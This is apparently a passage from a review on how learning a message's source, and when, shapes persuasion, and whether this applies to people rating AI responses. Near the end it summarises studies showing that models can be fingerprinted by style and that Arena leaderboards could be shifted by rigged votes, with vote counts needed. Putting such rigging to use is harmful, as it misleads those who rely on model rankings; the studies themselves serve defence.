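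A full comparison needs eight groups, one for each combination of argument strength, source credibility and timing. In many experiments, all participants learn the source after the message, so only four groups are needed.

When people write down their thoughts before learning the source, the source cannot have changed what they wrote. Random assignment makes the lists similar in the high- and low-credibility groups. If the groups still end up with different attitudes, the source must have changed something else, perhaps people's confidence in the thoughts they listed, or perhaps it prompted new thoughts that they never wrote down.

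### Self-validation

Petty, Briñol and Tormala (2002) proposed that attitudes depend on people's confidence in their thoughts as well as on the thoughts themselves. If two people have the same objection to a proposal, the one who is sure the objection is good will end up more opposed than the one who suspects they have missed something. The researchers called this process self-validation because people judge the validity of their own thoughts rather than the message.

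A simple formula captures the idea. Give each thought a direction v, which is +1 if it favours the proposal and −1 if it doesn't, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The attitude is then the sum over all the thoughts:

attitude = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

Suppose someone has one favourable thought and four objections. If their confidence in each thought is 0.5, their attitude is 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5. If their confidence rises to 0.9, their attitude falls to −2.7. For someone with four favourable thoughts and one objection, the same rise in confidence moves the attitude from +1.5 to +2.7. The two attitudes move in opposite directions, although neither person has had a new thought.

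Real attitudes won't follow this sum exactly, but researchers can test the pattern. Requero and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Attitudes toward hiring people with disabilities*, using two studies of a hiring proposal. They asked participants directly for either positive or negative thoughts about the proposal, instead of using strong and weak arguments to prompt them. This avoids one problem with the standard experiment, where strong and weak messages differ in the information they contain as well as in the thoughts they provoke.

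Requero and colleagues measured how confident people were in their thoughts in their first study, and raised or lowered that confidence in their second. In both studies, greater confidence went with more favourable attitudes among people with positive thoughts and less favourable attitudes among people with negative thoughts. The second study is better evidence that confidence itself has this effect, because confident people may differ from unconfident people in other ways, such as how much they already know.

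Neither study varied when people learned about a source. Both support the link between thought confidence and attitudes, which is one part of the explanation for the timing effect. The other part is that naming the source after the message changes thought confidence.

### When a credible source reduces persuasion

Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) tested what happens when people learn the source after they have reacted to the message. In two experiments, people who had mostly positive thoughts about the message, for instance because its arguments were strong, had more favourable attitudes if the source was highly credible than if it was less credible. People who had mostly negative thoughts had less favourable attitudes if the source was highly credible.

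According to the self-validation account, an expert's name can make readers more confident in their criticisms of the expert's message because they consider whether they had good information to react to. They can assume an expert's facts are accurate, so their objections seem sound, whereas objections to a message from an unreliable source may rest on false claims.

Another possible explanation doesn't involve thought confidence. An expert who recommends a product should know the best arguments for it, so if the expert offers only weak ones, there are probably no better ones. If a child writes the same message, there may well be better arguments that the child didn't know.

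Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. An expert finds a strong argument for 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. A novice finds one for 30% of good products and 20% of bad ones. A reader who works out the chances would conclude:

| | Chance that the product is good, if an expert wrote the message | If a novice wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 82% | 60% |
| Weak argument | 11% | 47% |

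The numbers are invented, but they produce the same reversal that Tormala and colleagues found, in which the expert's name helps a strong message and hurts a weak one. Here the reversal happens just because the reader draws a sensible conclusion from the evidence.

Varying when people learn the source can help separate these explanations. A reader who only weighs the evidence should reach the same conclusion whether the name comes first or last, because the name and the arguments are the same either way. Self-validation, however, requires people to have thoughts before they learn the source.

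### The same source at two different times

Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2007) found that a source's credibility affected how favorable people's thoughts about a message were when they learned the source first, and how confident they were in those thoughts when they learned it afterwards.

People who learn the source before reading a message interpret the message with that source in mind. If they trust the source, they may give a vague claim the benefit of the doubt and so have fewer objections. A high majority rating might make Priya, the rater scoring advice for a tenant in the previous section, read generously in the same way. If people learn the source afterwards, they have already read the vague claim and objected to it, so the source can only affect how much they trust their objection, unless they go back and reconsider the claim.

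The simple formula shows how different the consequences can be. Suppose that weak arguments normally produce one favourable thought and four objections, and strong arguments the reverse. If people learn the source first, a trusted one turns one objection into a favourable thought, and confidence is 0.7 whatever the source. If they learn it afterwards, the thoughts stay as they were, but confidence is 0.9 for a trusted source and 0.5 for a distrusted one. The attitudes would then be:

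| | Weak arguments, distrusted source | Weak arguments, trusted source | Strong arguments, distrusted source | Strong arguments, trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source named first | −2.1 | −0.7 | +2.1 | +3.5 |
| Source named afterwards | −1.5 | −2.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 |

In this illustration, a trusted source always helps if people learn of it before the message. If they learn of it afterwards, it helps strong arguments but hurts weak ones. The predictions are therefore opposite only when the arguments are weak, so a study that used only strong messages could easily miss the difference.

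The 2007 result counts against the idea that people only weigh the evidence, because that idea doesn't explain why the order would matter. Some people may still reason this way as well. For example, someone who learns only afterwards that an expert wrote a weak message could trust their own objections more and also conclude that the expert had no better arguments.

### Learning that most people agree or disagree

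Horcajo, Petty and Briñol (2010), in *The effects of majority versus minority source status on persuasion*, applied the same idea to majority support rather than expertise. In their experiment on the unfamiliar company, students read strong or weak arguments and listed their thoughts. Half then learned that 86% of their fellow students supported the company, and the other half learned that only 14% did. Everyone rated their confidence in those thoughts, then their attitude to the company.

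Students who had read the weak arguments mostly had negative thoughts. They were more confident in those thoughts after learning that most students supported the company than after learning that most students shared their negative view.

One would expect the opposite if people simply felt surer when others agreed with them. Participants in Lorenz and colleagues' study became more confident as their estimates converged, and the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment seemed less sure of findings that the AI had not flagged.

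Petty suggested that people may take pride in having seen through something that most others accept. That could explain why students with negative thoughts became more confident, but not why those who had read strong arguments did. According to Ohio State University, learning of wide support after reading the message also gives people with positive thoughts more confidence, though they have not seen through anything. Their confidence would need a second explanation, such as reassurance from the majority. Self-validation explains both cases in the same way, because on that account majority support makes people trust their reactions to the message more, whether those reactions are positive or negative.

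Every student in the company experiment learned one of the two figures, so the comparison can't show whether the 86% raised confidence or the 14% lowered it.

Petty drew advice for persuaders from these results. Someone with weak arguments should mention majority support at the start, hoping that people will rely on the majority instead of looking for flaws. Mentioning it at the end will only strengthen the objections people have already thought of. Someone with strong arguments can gain by mentioning it at the end.

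### Older experiments on timing

Researchers were varying when people learned the source long before they measured thought confidence. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), who ran one of these timing experiments, proposed that people think up fewer arguments of their own when they trust the source from the start. On this account, early trust helps persuade opponents, who would otherwise have thought of objections, but it can make the message less persuasive to supporters, who would otherwise have thought of further reasons in favour.

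A credible source named first could therefore also reduce persuasion, but for a different reason. In the older account, an already favourable audience has fewer positive thoughts than it otherwise would, whereas in self-validation the audience has negative thoughts and trusts them more. Researchers who measure only the final attitude could mistake one effect for the other, so they also need the listed thoughts and the confidence ratings.

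*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) is a meta-analysis that combined 53 sets of data, with 4,502 participants, from experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after a message. Immediately after the message, people who thought its source was credible were more persuaded than people who thought it wasn't, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% range 0.29 to 0.41). By the later measurement, on average about two weeks after the first, the gap had shrunk to 0.21.

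They did not set out to test timing. However, their list of experiments includes four comparisons in which some participants learned the source before the message and others after it. One is from Weber (1971), two are from Pratkanis and colleagues (1988) and one is from Kumkale (2004). The table shows how much more persuasive the credible source was immediately after people had received both the message and the source, in standard deviations:

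| Experiment | People at each timing | Source before | Source after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | 17 before, 21 after | 0.36 | 1.48 |
| Pratkanis and colleagues, experiment 7 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Pratkanis and colleagues, experiments 10 and 11 | 160 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Kumkale | 40 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

In all four comparisons, credibility had a larger effect when people learned the source after the message, though sometimes only slightly, and chance could easily produce differences of this size. When the comparisons are weighted by precision, the effect is about 0.15 standard deviations larger with the late source, with a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Nearly half of that difference comes from Weber's small experiment, whose late group was such an outlier at the second measurement that Kumkale and colleagues left it out of their analysis. In experiment 7, a third group learned the source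 closer to the start of the message, and credibility had an effect of 1.05 in that group, larger than in the late group.

These comparisons do not support the idea that naming the source after the message stops it from influencing attitudes. They also can't confirm or refute the reversal that Tormala and colleagues reported, because the figures combine strong and weak arguments. If a credible source named late raised attitudes by 0.5 after strong arguments and lowered them by 0.5 after weak ones, the average effect across both would be zero, and credibility would seem not to matter.

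Another experiment in the meta-analysis shows that a source can matter again weeks after people have read the message. Kelman and Hovland (1953) measured attitudes immediately and then three weeks later. The credible source's advantage was 0.35 at first. Three weeks later, it was 0.02 among people the researchers had not reminded of the source and 0.75 among those they had. The 95% ranges for the two later figures overlap slightly (−0.39 to 0.42 and 0.32 to 1.18), but the gap is large for groups of about 90 people. People seem to have forgotten the source, or stopped connecting it with the message, and then used it again when reminded.

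### How much people need to think

Self-validation, in which learning the source after a message makes people more confident in their thoughts about it, can't happen if they skim the message and form no view of its arguments. Tormala and colleagues' 2007 comparison was of people who were thinking carefully, and Ohio State University stresses that the students had to develop their own ideas before they learned what the majority thought.

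People who do not think carefully about a message can use its source as a shortcut and may simply decide that an expert is probably right. A credible source should then help a weak message even if they learn the source after reading it. Learning afterwards that the source is credible could therefore raise one reader's opinion and lower another's, depending on how closely each had read the message.

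Kumkale and colleagues tested when people rely most on the source. They sorted the experiments by whether participants were likely to have an attitude to the topic already, and by how much they probably knew about it. The table gives the advantage of the credible source in standard deviations:

| | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
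| No earlier attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Earlier attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Earlier attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Knowledge made a statistically significant difference only among people who had no earlier attitude. Those who had neither an attitude nor much knowledge relied on the source most, and its effect on them also faded most over time. This fits the idea that they used the source as a shortcut, since attitudes that rest on little thought tend to fade. People who already had an attitude relied on the source less, however much they knew.

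Kumkale and colleagues inferred participants' attitudes and knowledge from the topic of each message rather than asking them. For example, they assumed that people had views on gun control but not on an invented product. The topics may have differed in other ways that affected the results. The researchers also excluded experiments in which participants did not see the credible source as more credible, so the averages apply to cases where people noticed the source and believed what they were told about it.

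The effect of a late source also depends on the balance of a person's thoughts. In the simple formula, two favourable thoughts and two objections cancel out, so the person's attitude is zero at any level of confidence. If a late source raises confidence equally in all of a person's thoughts, it should therefore have the greatest effect on people whose first reaction was clearly positive or negative. It might still move someone with mixed thoughts if it made them surer of one side than the other.

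### Which sources make people more confident

A source can apparently affect people's use of their own thoughts for reasons other than expertise. *Self-Validation by Ingroup Sources* compared a source from participants' own group with one from another group, using a proposal about solar power. Participants' thoughts predicted their attitudes better when the source belonged to their own group. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it can be written as:

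attitude = a + b × thoughts + c × source + d × (thoughts × source)

"Thoughts" measures how favourable a person's thoughts are, and "source" is 1 for a member of their own group and 0 for an outsider. The slope linking thoughts to attitudes is b for an outsider and b + d for a group member. If self-validation occurs, d should be positive, so a source from their own group would make favourable people more favourable and critical people more critical. A general liking for one's own group would raise everyone's attitude by the same amount, and would appear in c.

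People's views before they see the message may change which source has this effect. *Source Credibility and Persuasion*, a later study of the role of message position in self-validation, distinguishes messages that support people's existing views from messages that oppose them. When a message supports their view, people want to confirm that view, and the study predicts that a credible source will make them more confident in their thoughts. When a message opposes their view, they may want to defend themselves. They might then trust their objections without needing a credible source, or even be glad to find that the source lacks credibility.

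Other experiments suggest that the source's expertise still matters when people resist an unwelcome message. Participants who argued against such a message became more certain of their original attitude if the message came from an expert, but not if it came from someone with little expertise, perhaps because resisting an expert seems like a better test of one's opinion. These experiments measured certainty about the attitude as a whole rather than confidence in particular thoughts, so they do not directly contradict the idea that people who feel threatened need less reassurance from the source.

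### How secure is the timing effect?

Requero and colleagues found a link between thought confidence and attitudes both when they measured confidence and when they changed it, and the solar power study found a similar pattern with a different kind of source. There is less support for the claim that the same source changes thoughts when named before a message and confidence when named after it. That claim rests mainly on the 2007 paper.

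Much of this work also comes from a small group of collaborators. Petty and Briñol co-wrote the 2002, 2006, 2007 and 2010 papers, Briñol also worked on the hiring studies, and Horcajo worked on both the majority experiments and the solar power study. When researchers share methods and materials, the same weaknesses may affect several of their studies. For instance, if asking people to list their thoughts and rate their confidence in them makes people pay unusual attention to that confidence, every experiment that does this will overstate the role of confidence.

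An independent test of the reversal would not need many people if the effect is substantial. Suppose that a credible source raises attitudes to a weak message by 0.3 standard deviations when people learn the source before the message, and lowers them by 0.3 when they learn it afterwards. Four groups of about 87 people (two sources at two timings) would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If the effects were half that size, each group would need about 350 people, or nearly 1,400 in total. That is more than eight times as many as took part at either timing in the largest of the four older comparisons.

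## Do the persuasion findings hold for rating tasks?

The timing effect in persuasion might not apply to people who rate AI responses, even if a large study confirmed it. Raters answer a different question, often record their score before they learn the source, and may think much less about each text.

### How the two tasks differ

Suppose an AI response argues that a city should build a tram line. A persuasion researcher would ask readers how much they support the tram, while a rating study would ask how good the response is. Someone can think the response is good and still oppose the tram, so knowing the response's source could change a reader's answer to one question without changing their answer to the other.

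Tormala, Briñol and Petty's *When credibility attacks* (2006) found that a weak message became less persuasive when people learned after reading it that its source was credible. One explanation for this reversal is that if an expert can find only weak arguments for the tram, readers may conclude that there are no better ones. This explanation also doesn't apply to ratings, because raters answer a different question. A lack of better arguments is a reason to oppose the tram, but not to mark down the response, whose arguments are equally weak whoever wrote them.

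"After" also means something different in the two settings. In the persuasion experiments, people stated their attitude only after learning the source, whereas Arena's users vote before the names appear. The persuasion result could apply only where raters learn the name after reading but before scoring, or where they can revise a score. The first case might happen by accident, for instance if a rating form prints the model's name below a long response.

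Self-validation also depends on how the source is related to the message, because learning the source's name has to make readers more confident that the information they reacted to was accurate. A model's name can do this because the model wrote the response, whereas earlier raters didn't write it and don't vouch for its facts.

Knowing that a response came from a respected model should make a rater more confident in only some objections. Suppose the response says that the tram will carry 40,000 passengers a day and will therefore pay for itself. One reader objects that passenger numbers alone don't show whether fares will cover the costs. If the figure comes from a reliable source, that reader can be more confident that the objection identifies a real weakness. If another reader objects that the figure is wrong, a reliable source should make that reader less confident. Raters of AI responses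 spend much of their time looking for false statements, so a respected name may often make them less confident in their criticisms.

The amount of thought also differs. A participant in a persuasion study typically reads one message and lists their thoughts about it. A paid rater may score dozens of responses in a day on subjects that don't affect them. By the fiftieth, the rater may hardly form an opinion of the text, let alone ask whether that opinion is sound. Chaiken (1980) describes an older view of the audience as a "lazy organism" that accepts or rejects a message because of its source, without absorbing the arguments. This view may fit a tired rater better than self-validation does.

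Written criteria could strengthen or weaken self-validation effects. Instructions to list every error make raters form the critical thoughts that self-validation requires. But if the instructions also fix the penalty for each error, raters' confidence in those thoughts has less influence on the rating. A rater who must deduct two points for a missing safety warning will do so whether they feel fairly sure or completely sure that the warning was important.

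### Predictions for a model's name

Suppose Priya, the rater from the earlier examples, is scoring another answer to the tenant who wants a deposit back. The answer is fluent and well organised, but it doesn't explain what to do if the landlord refuses to pay. Priya learns either that a well-regarded model wrote it or that an unknown one did.

The table shows how her score under the well-regarded name should compare with her score under the unknown name, according to four accounts of how sources affect people's judgments. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on people rating AI responses.

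| Account | Name shown before reading | Name shown after reading, before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: a good model probably gave a good answer | Higher | Higher |
| Biased reading: the name changes what she notices and how she interprets it | Higher | Little change, unless she rereads |
| Self-validation: the name changes how sure she is of her criticism | No prediction, as she has no thoughts yet | Lower |
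| Rational use of evidence: the name counts where she can't judge for herself | No change for a plain omission, higher for a doubtful fact | The same as before reading |

The four accounts make mostly the same predictions when the name is shown before reading, so it would be hard to tell them apart in a study that used only this timing. Their predictions differ when Priya learns the name after noticing the flaw but before recording her score. A prestigious name might then lower the score, contrary to what most people would expect. Once she has locked in her score, all four accounts predict no change to it.

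Self-validation and rational use of evidence can even predict opposite changes in how sure she is of a criticism. Suppose a serious flaw costs four points on the seven-point scale, and Priya scales the deduction by her confidence c that the flaw is real and important:

score = 7 − 4c

If her confidence about the omission were 0.5 for an unknown model and 0.9 for a well-regarded one, as self-validation might predict, her scores would be 5.0 and 3.4. The prestigious name would lower the answer's score by 1.6 points.

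Suppose the flaw is a statement Priya suspects is false. In the earlier example of two models with known records, an apparent error was real 21% of the time for the more accurate model and 61% of the time for the less accurate one. If she uses those figures as her confidence that the statement is false, she gives the more accurate model 6.2 and the less accurate one 4.6, so this time the more accurate model's name gives it a 1.6-point advantage.

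To establish self-validation, researchers would need to check whether learning the model's name late made Priya surer of her criticism. A lower score alone would not show this, because she might have expected more from a famous model and marked it down out of disappointment.

### Predictions for a majority rating

The majority in Horcajo and colleagues' company experiment endorsed what the message recommended but had given no opinion of the message itself. The equivalent for Priya would be learning that most housing advisers agree with the answer's advice. The advisers could be right even though the answer leaves out an important step, so their agreement needn't make her doubt her criticism.

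A majority rating is an opinion of the answer being rated. If Priya was about to give an answer a 3 and most earlier raters gave it a 6, they disagree with her on the same question she is answering. The table compares her predicted score after seeing a majority rating of 6 with the score she would give without seeing one.

| Account | Rating of 6 shown before reading | Rating of 6 shown after reading, before scoring |
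|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Higher | Higher |
| Biased reading | Higher | Little change, unless she rereads |
| Self-validation | No prediction, as she has no thoughts yet | Lower if the 6 makes her trust her criticism more, higher if it makes her doubt it |
| Rational use of evidence | Higher | Higher by the same amount |

Self-validation gives no clear prediction here because Priya could interpret a high majority rating in two ways. She might take it as a sign that the answer's information is good, and so feel that her criticism is well founded. Or she might conclude that she has misjudged the answer. The second interpretation seems more natural, since the other raters saw the same answer and apparently didn't mind the omission.

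The available experiments also suggest that raters tend to agree with the crowd. Workers in Eickhoff's experiment followed invented vote counts, and many of Teplitskiy and colleagues' scientific reviewers revised their scores after seeing invented scores. Neither experiment used AI responses, but both showed people other judges' supposed verdicts on the item they were judging, which the company experiment did not.

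A majority rating of 3 would be less useful for testing the theories. It could make Priya surer of her criticism through self-validation, through ordinary reassurance, or because independent agreement is good evidence that she is right.

### Do AI labels make messages less persuasive?

Several recent experiments measured how much AI-written messages changed people's minds under different source labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans about one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message of about 100 words by GPT-4o. Before they read it, the researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the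 rest nothing about the author.

| Label | Average rise in support | Judged accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human expert | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. After adjusting for people's starting views, the rise in support was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% range: 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger). The experiment therefore rules out a collapse in persuasion, but the AI label could still have reduced the message's effect by about a quarter.

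Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and every message cited studies or reports and quoted an expert. Readers could rely on that evidence instead of the author's name. The experiment also named the source only before the message, so it can't test the timing effect.

Studies of conversations have had mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. It reduced their confidence by similar amounts whether the researchers called it an AI or an "expert". However, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected it was an AI.

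*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for beliefs about COVID-19 and found a large difference. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when people thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought their partner was a person. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those people may have been harder to persuade. But Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded people who had detected the AI, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole disagreement between the studies. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their health, or that people have become warier of chatbots.

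A label can also fail because it tells people what they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more.

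Like the people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, people who rate AI models usually know that every response comes from an AI, so an AI label would add little. A model's name does tell them something new, so the finding that AI labels didn't reduce persuasion is weak evidence that names would leave scores unchanged.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A strong warning that the model was biased against the participant's party cut the average change in belief by 28%. Warned participants also wrote more and argued more. This fits biased reading better than use of the warning as a shortcut, which would have let them dismiss the model and write less. The warning presented the model as a political opponent, though, and a rater who merely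 thinks less of one company's model may not bother to argue with it.

### How can judged quality fall when persuasion doesn't?

Suppose a reader learns from a message labeled as AI-written that a college sport earns far more than its players receive. That fact may persuade the reader that players deserve a salary, even if the reader thinks little of AI writing. But the same reader, if asked to rate the message, may mark it down for seeming insincere or for taking no effort. The label changes the reader's opinion of the author, which affects the rating but not the reader's reason for supporting salaries.

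Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, measured opinions of the author and of the advice separately. In their first experiment, 1,003 Americans read advice on problems such as global warming. Readers of ChatGPT's advice rated its author's competence at 4.95 out of 7 if they knew an AI had written it and 5.35 if they did not. Their ratings of the advice and their willingness to share it hardly differed. If opinions of the author made up 30% of a single "overall quality" score, the 0.40 drop would lower that score by 0.12 points, even though readers rated the advice about the same.

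The paper's methods section says that people in the groups who learned the author's identity did not know it when they evaluated the content. This may be a mistake, since the description fits the other groups better. If the description is correct, the content ratings were blind and could not have shown an effect of the label.

Other work also finds that people's opinions of a text or its author change more easily than what they do with the text. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which disclosing AI use changed how people evaluated content more readily than whether they chose or shared it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But a judgement of persuasiveness is itself a rating, and Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier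 evidence that ratings of political messages need not match how much the messages change people's minds.

A label could plausibly lower the judged quality of a text without weakening its effect on people's attitudes, but the evidence for this comes mostly from comparing different studies. None of these experiments shows both results in the same people. Gallegos and colleagues detected no change in either judged accuracy or persuasion, while DiGiuseppe and Robison found that both fell.

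The separation should also depend on what makes a message convincing. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) labeled misleading AI-made images, and even a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief in what the images seemed to show. A picture of an event is good evidence only if a camera recorded the event, so the label removes the reason to believe it. A label doesn't weaken a statistic in the same way if readers can look the statistic up.

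### Early and late labels on the same messages

Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, came closer to a rating task. They showed 1,500 Americans four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and asked them to rate how credible each one was. Some participants saw a label on each post saying that AI had generated or edited it. Another group learned of AI use only after rating all four posts.

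The early labels lowered credibility ratings by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The late notice could not affect those ratings, because participants had already given them, but it reduced trust in the CDC by 0.50 points more than the early labels did. The notice also said that the CDC had chosen to hide its use of AI, and people may have been reacting to that, so the larger drop in trust doesn't show that late information is more powerful.

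The early labels also seem to have affected what people learned from the posts. Long and colleagues report that people who saw them knew 17% less, but their statistical model gives 17% lower odds of a correct answer. That is a drop of only about three percentage points, since people answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average. This still suggests that an early label can change how people read, although the eye-tracking study of health answers found that people looked more at a text with an AI label.

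In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan rated the supposed author of several texts, learned what share of each text AI had supposedly written, and rated the author again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability generally fell, most sharply for personal writing such as letters. A late reveal can therefore change a judgement that people have already made if they are free to revise it. But the participants were judging a person who had apparently used AI, so the finding may not apply to raters who learn a model's name, because they aren't judging a person.

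### What would justify applying the persuasion findings to ratings?

The most convincing evidence would be the same reversal in scores. A well-regarded name would have to raise the scores of both good and flawed responses when shown before reading, but raise the scores of good responses and lower those of flawed ones when shown afterward. Raters would also have to notice the same flaws under either name and be more confident about them under the well-regarded one. If the scores reversed but confidence did not change, disappointment would explain the result better than self-validation.

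The reversal would also have to persist under ordinary working conditions. If it appeared on the first response a rater judged but was gone by the fiftieth, it would matter for an expert who studies a few answers closely but hardly at all for large annotation projects. If it appeared for omissions but not for suspected false statements, it would have little relevance to raters who mainly check facts.

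Majority ratings need their own test, because a reversal with model names would not show how raters respond to them. In this test, raters who have noticed a flaw in a response would learn that most others scored it highly. The company experiment would be a useful guide if they then gave the response a lower score than raters who saw no majority rating. It would not be if they moved towards the majority, as the experiments with workers and reviewers suggest they would.

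## Does hiding the name make a rating blind?

A study that measures how a model's name affects ratings needs some raters who judge the responses without seeing the name. But raters who aren't shown the name may still work it out, or wrongly believe they have, and either can change the score.

### How a model's identity leaks

Sometimes the response contains the model's name. A rater might read an answer that begins "As Claude, I can't give legal advice", and many models will name themselves if a user asks. Arena discards votes when this happens, but a name filter can't detect when a rater recognizes a model by its writing style.

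In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to name the model that wrote each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and to explain their answers. The three most accurate gave similar descriptions of how the big companies' models write. They said that OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, that Claude treats opposing views charitably and puts spaces around its dashes, and that Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés. Someone who uses one of these products every day may notice such habits too.

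Layout can also reveal which model wrote a response. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*) masked the words in responses from five chatbots, leaving only elements such as headings, bold type and lists. A program trained on the masked responses identified the right chatbot 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

If a website shows words as the model produces them, raters also see how fast the model writes, and a long pause may suggest a model that reasons before it answers. An organiser can prevent this by showing both finished responses at once. Raters can also learn a model's habits when its name is revealed after they rate it, as Arena does after each vote, and this is harder to prevent.

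### How reliably can programs identify a model?

Desai and colleagues used texts from 34 models made by 11 companies. The three most accurate judges named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for 12% to 35% of the texts by the other eight companies' models. They rarely named the exact model. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. If people recognise models in the same way, hiding the name would conceal the exact model better than it would conceal the company.

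Identifying a model matters most on public leaderboards, where someone who recognises it can vote for it every time. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could tell if a particular model had written a response. For most of the models they tested, it was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

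They then simulated dishonest voting on past Arena data. According to the paper's table, moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, although the text gives a figure below 1,000. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. In one simulation, a model rose one place over about 27,000 new votes with ordinary voting and 15 places with rigged voting.

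Neither team interfered with the real leaderboard, and Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate it. Arena already limited how often people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious voting patterns, and it was adding logins and more bot checks. Huang and colleagues conclude that such defences make manipulation much more expensive but can't rule it out. The defences also don't blind an honest voter who recognises a model and likes its maker.

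Image models may be even easier to identify. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a program's first guess among 22 models was right 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% by chance. The program was also 99% accurate at deciding whether one particular model had made an image, but always answering "no" would have been about 95% accurate. The researchers did not test how much identifying models this way could change a ranking.

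### Can people recognise a model?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often ordinary raters can name the model behind a response without help. In the closest studies, people often did badly at telling AI writing from human writing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 people could not reliably tell AI-written news from human-written news, whichever of six models had produced it. People who claimed more expertise judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), so experienced raters may be harder to blind.

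Some models are also easier to spot than others. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 people picked out the human conversation 61% of the time, but did worse when Llama 3 wrote the artificial one than when GPT-4o did. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that people distinguished human text from GPT-2's 57.9% of the time and from GPT-3's 49.9%, where chance was 50%. They were about equally confident in both cases, so a rater who feels sure who wrote a text may be wrong.

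Programs' success at identification is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared the two directly on a related task, picking a scientific paper's author from five candidates after reading only the title and abstract. An AI model chose correctly 42% of the time and people 11%. Random guessing would have given 20%, so something probably led people towards the wrong candidates.

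Recognising the source does not necessarily change the rating. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists distinguished AI answers from therapists' answers better than chance, but those who could tell them apart did not give detectably different ratings.

Telling AI from human writing is a different skill from telling two AI models apart, and could be easier or harder. Someone who has cast hundreds of votes on Arena has far more practice than most participants in these studies.

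### A wrong guess can also bias a score

A rater who thinks a famous model wrote a response may score it higher, even if the guess is wrong. In Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, false labels shifted people's choices almost as much as true ones did, though raters may believe their own guesses less strongly than they believe a label.

If wrong guesses are spread evenly among the models, they give each model a similar bonus or penalty and add noise to the results. They distort the results more when raters keep mistaking one model for another. The three most accurate judges in Desai and colleagues' study attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. The researchers note that this fits reports of other companies training models on Claude's output.

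Suppose people make the same mistake, and believing that Claude wrote a response adds half a point to its score. If 60% of raters think Claude wrote Kimi K3's responses, Kimi K3's average score rises by 0.3 points. Hiding Kimi K3's name therefore doesn't protect its score from raters' opinions of Claude, even if no one recognises Kimi K3.

Raters may also guess a well-known model by default. When Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program on several models' responses but left out Grok's, it attributed 83% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. People who know only one chatbot by name might make a similar mistake.

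### How to test whether raters were blind

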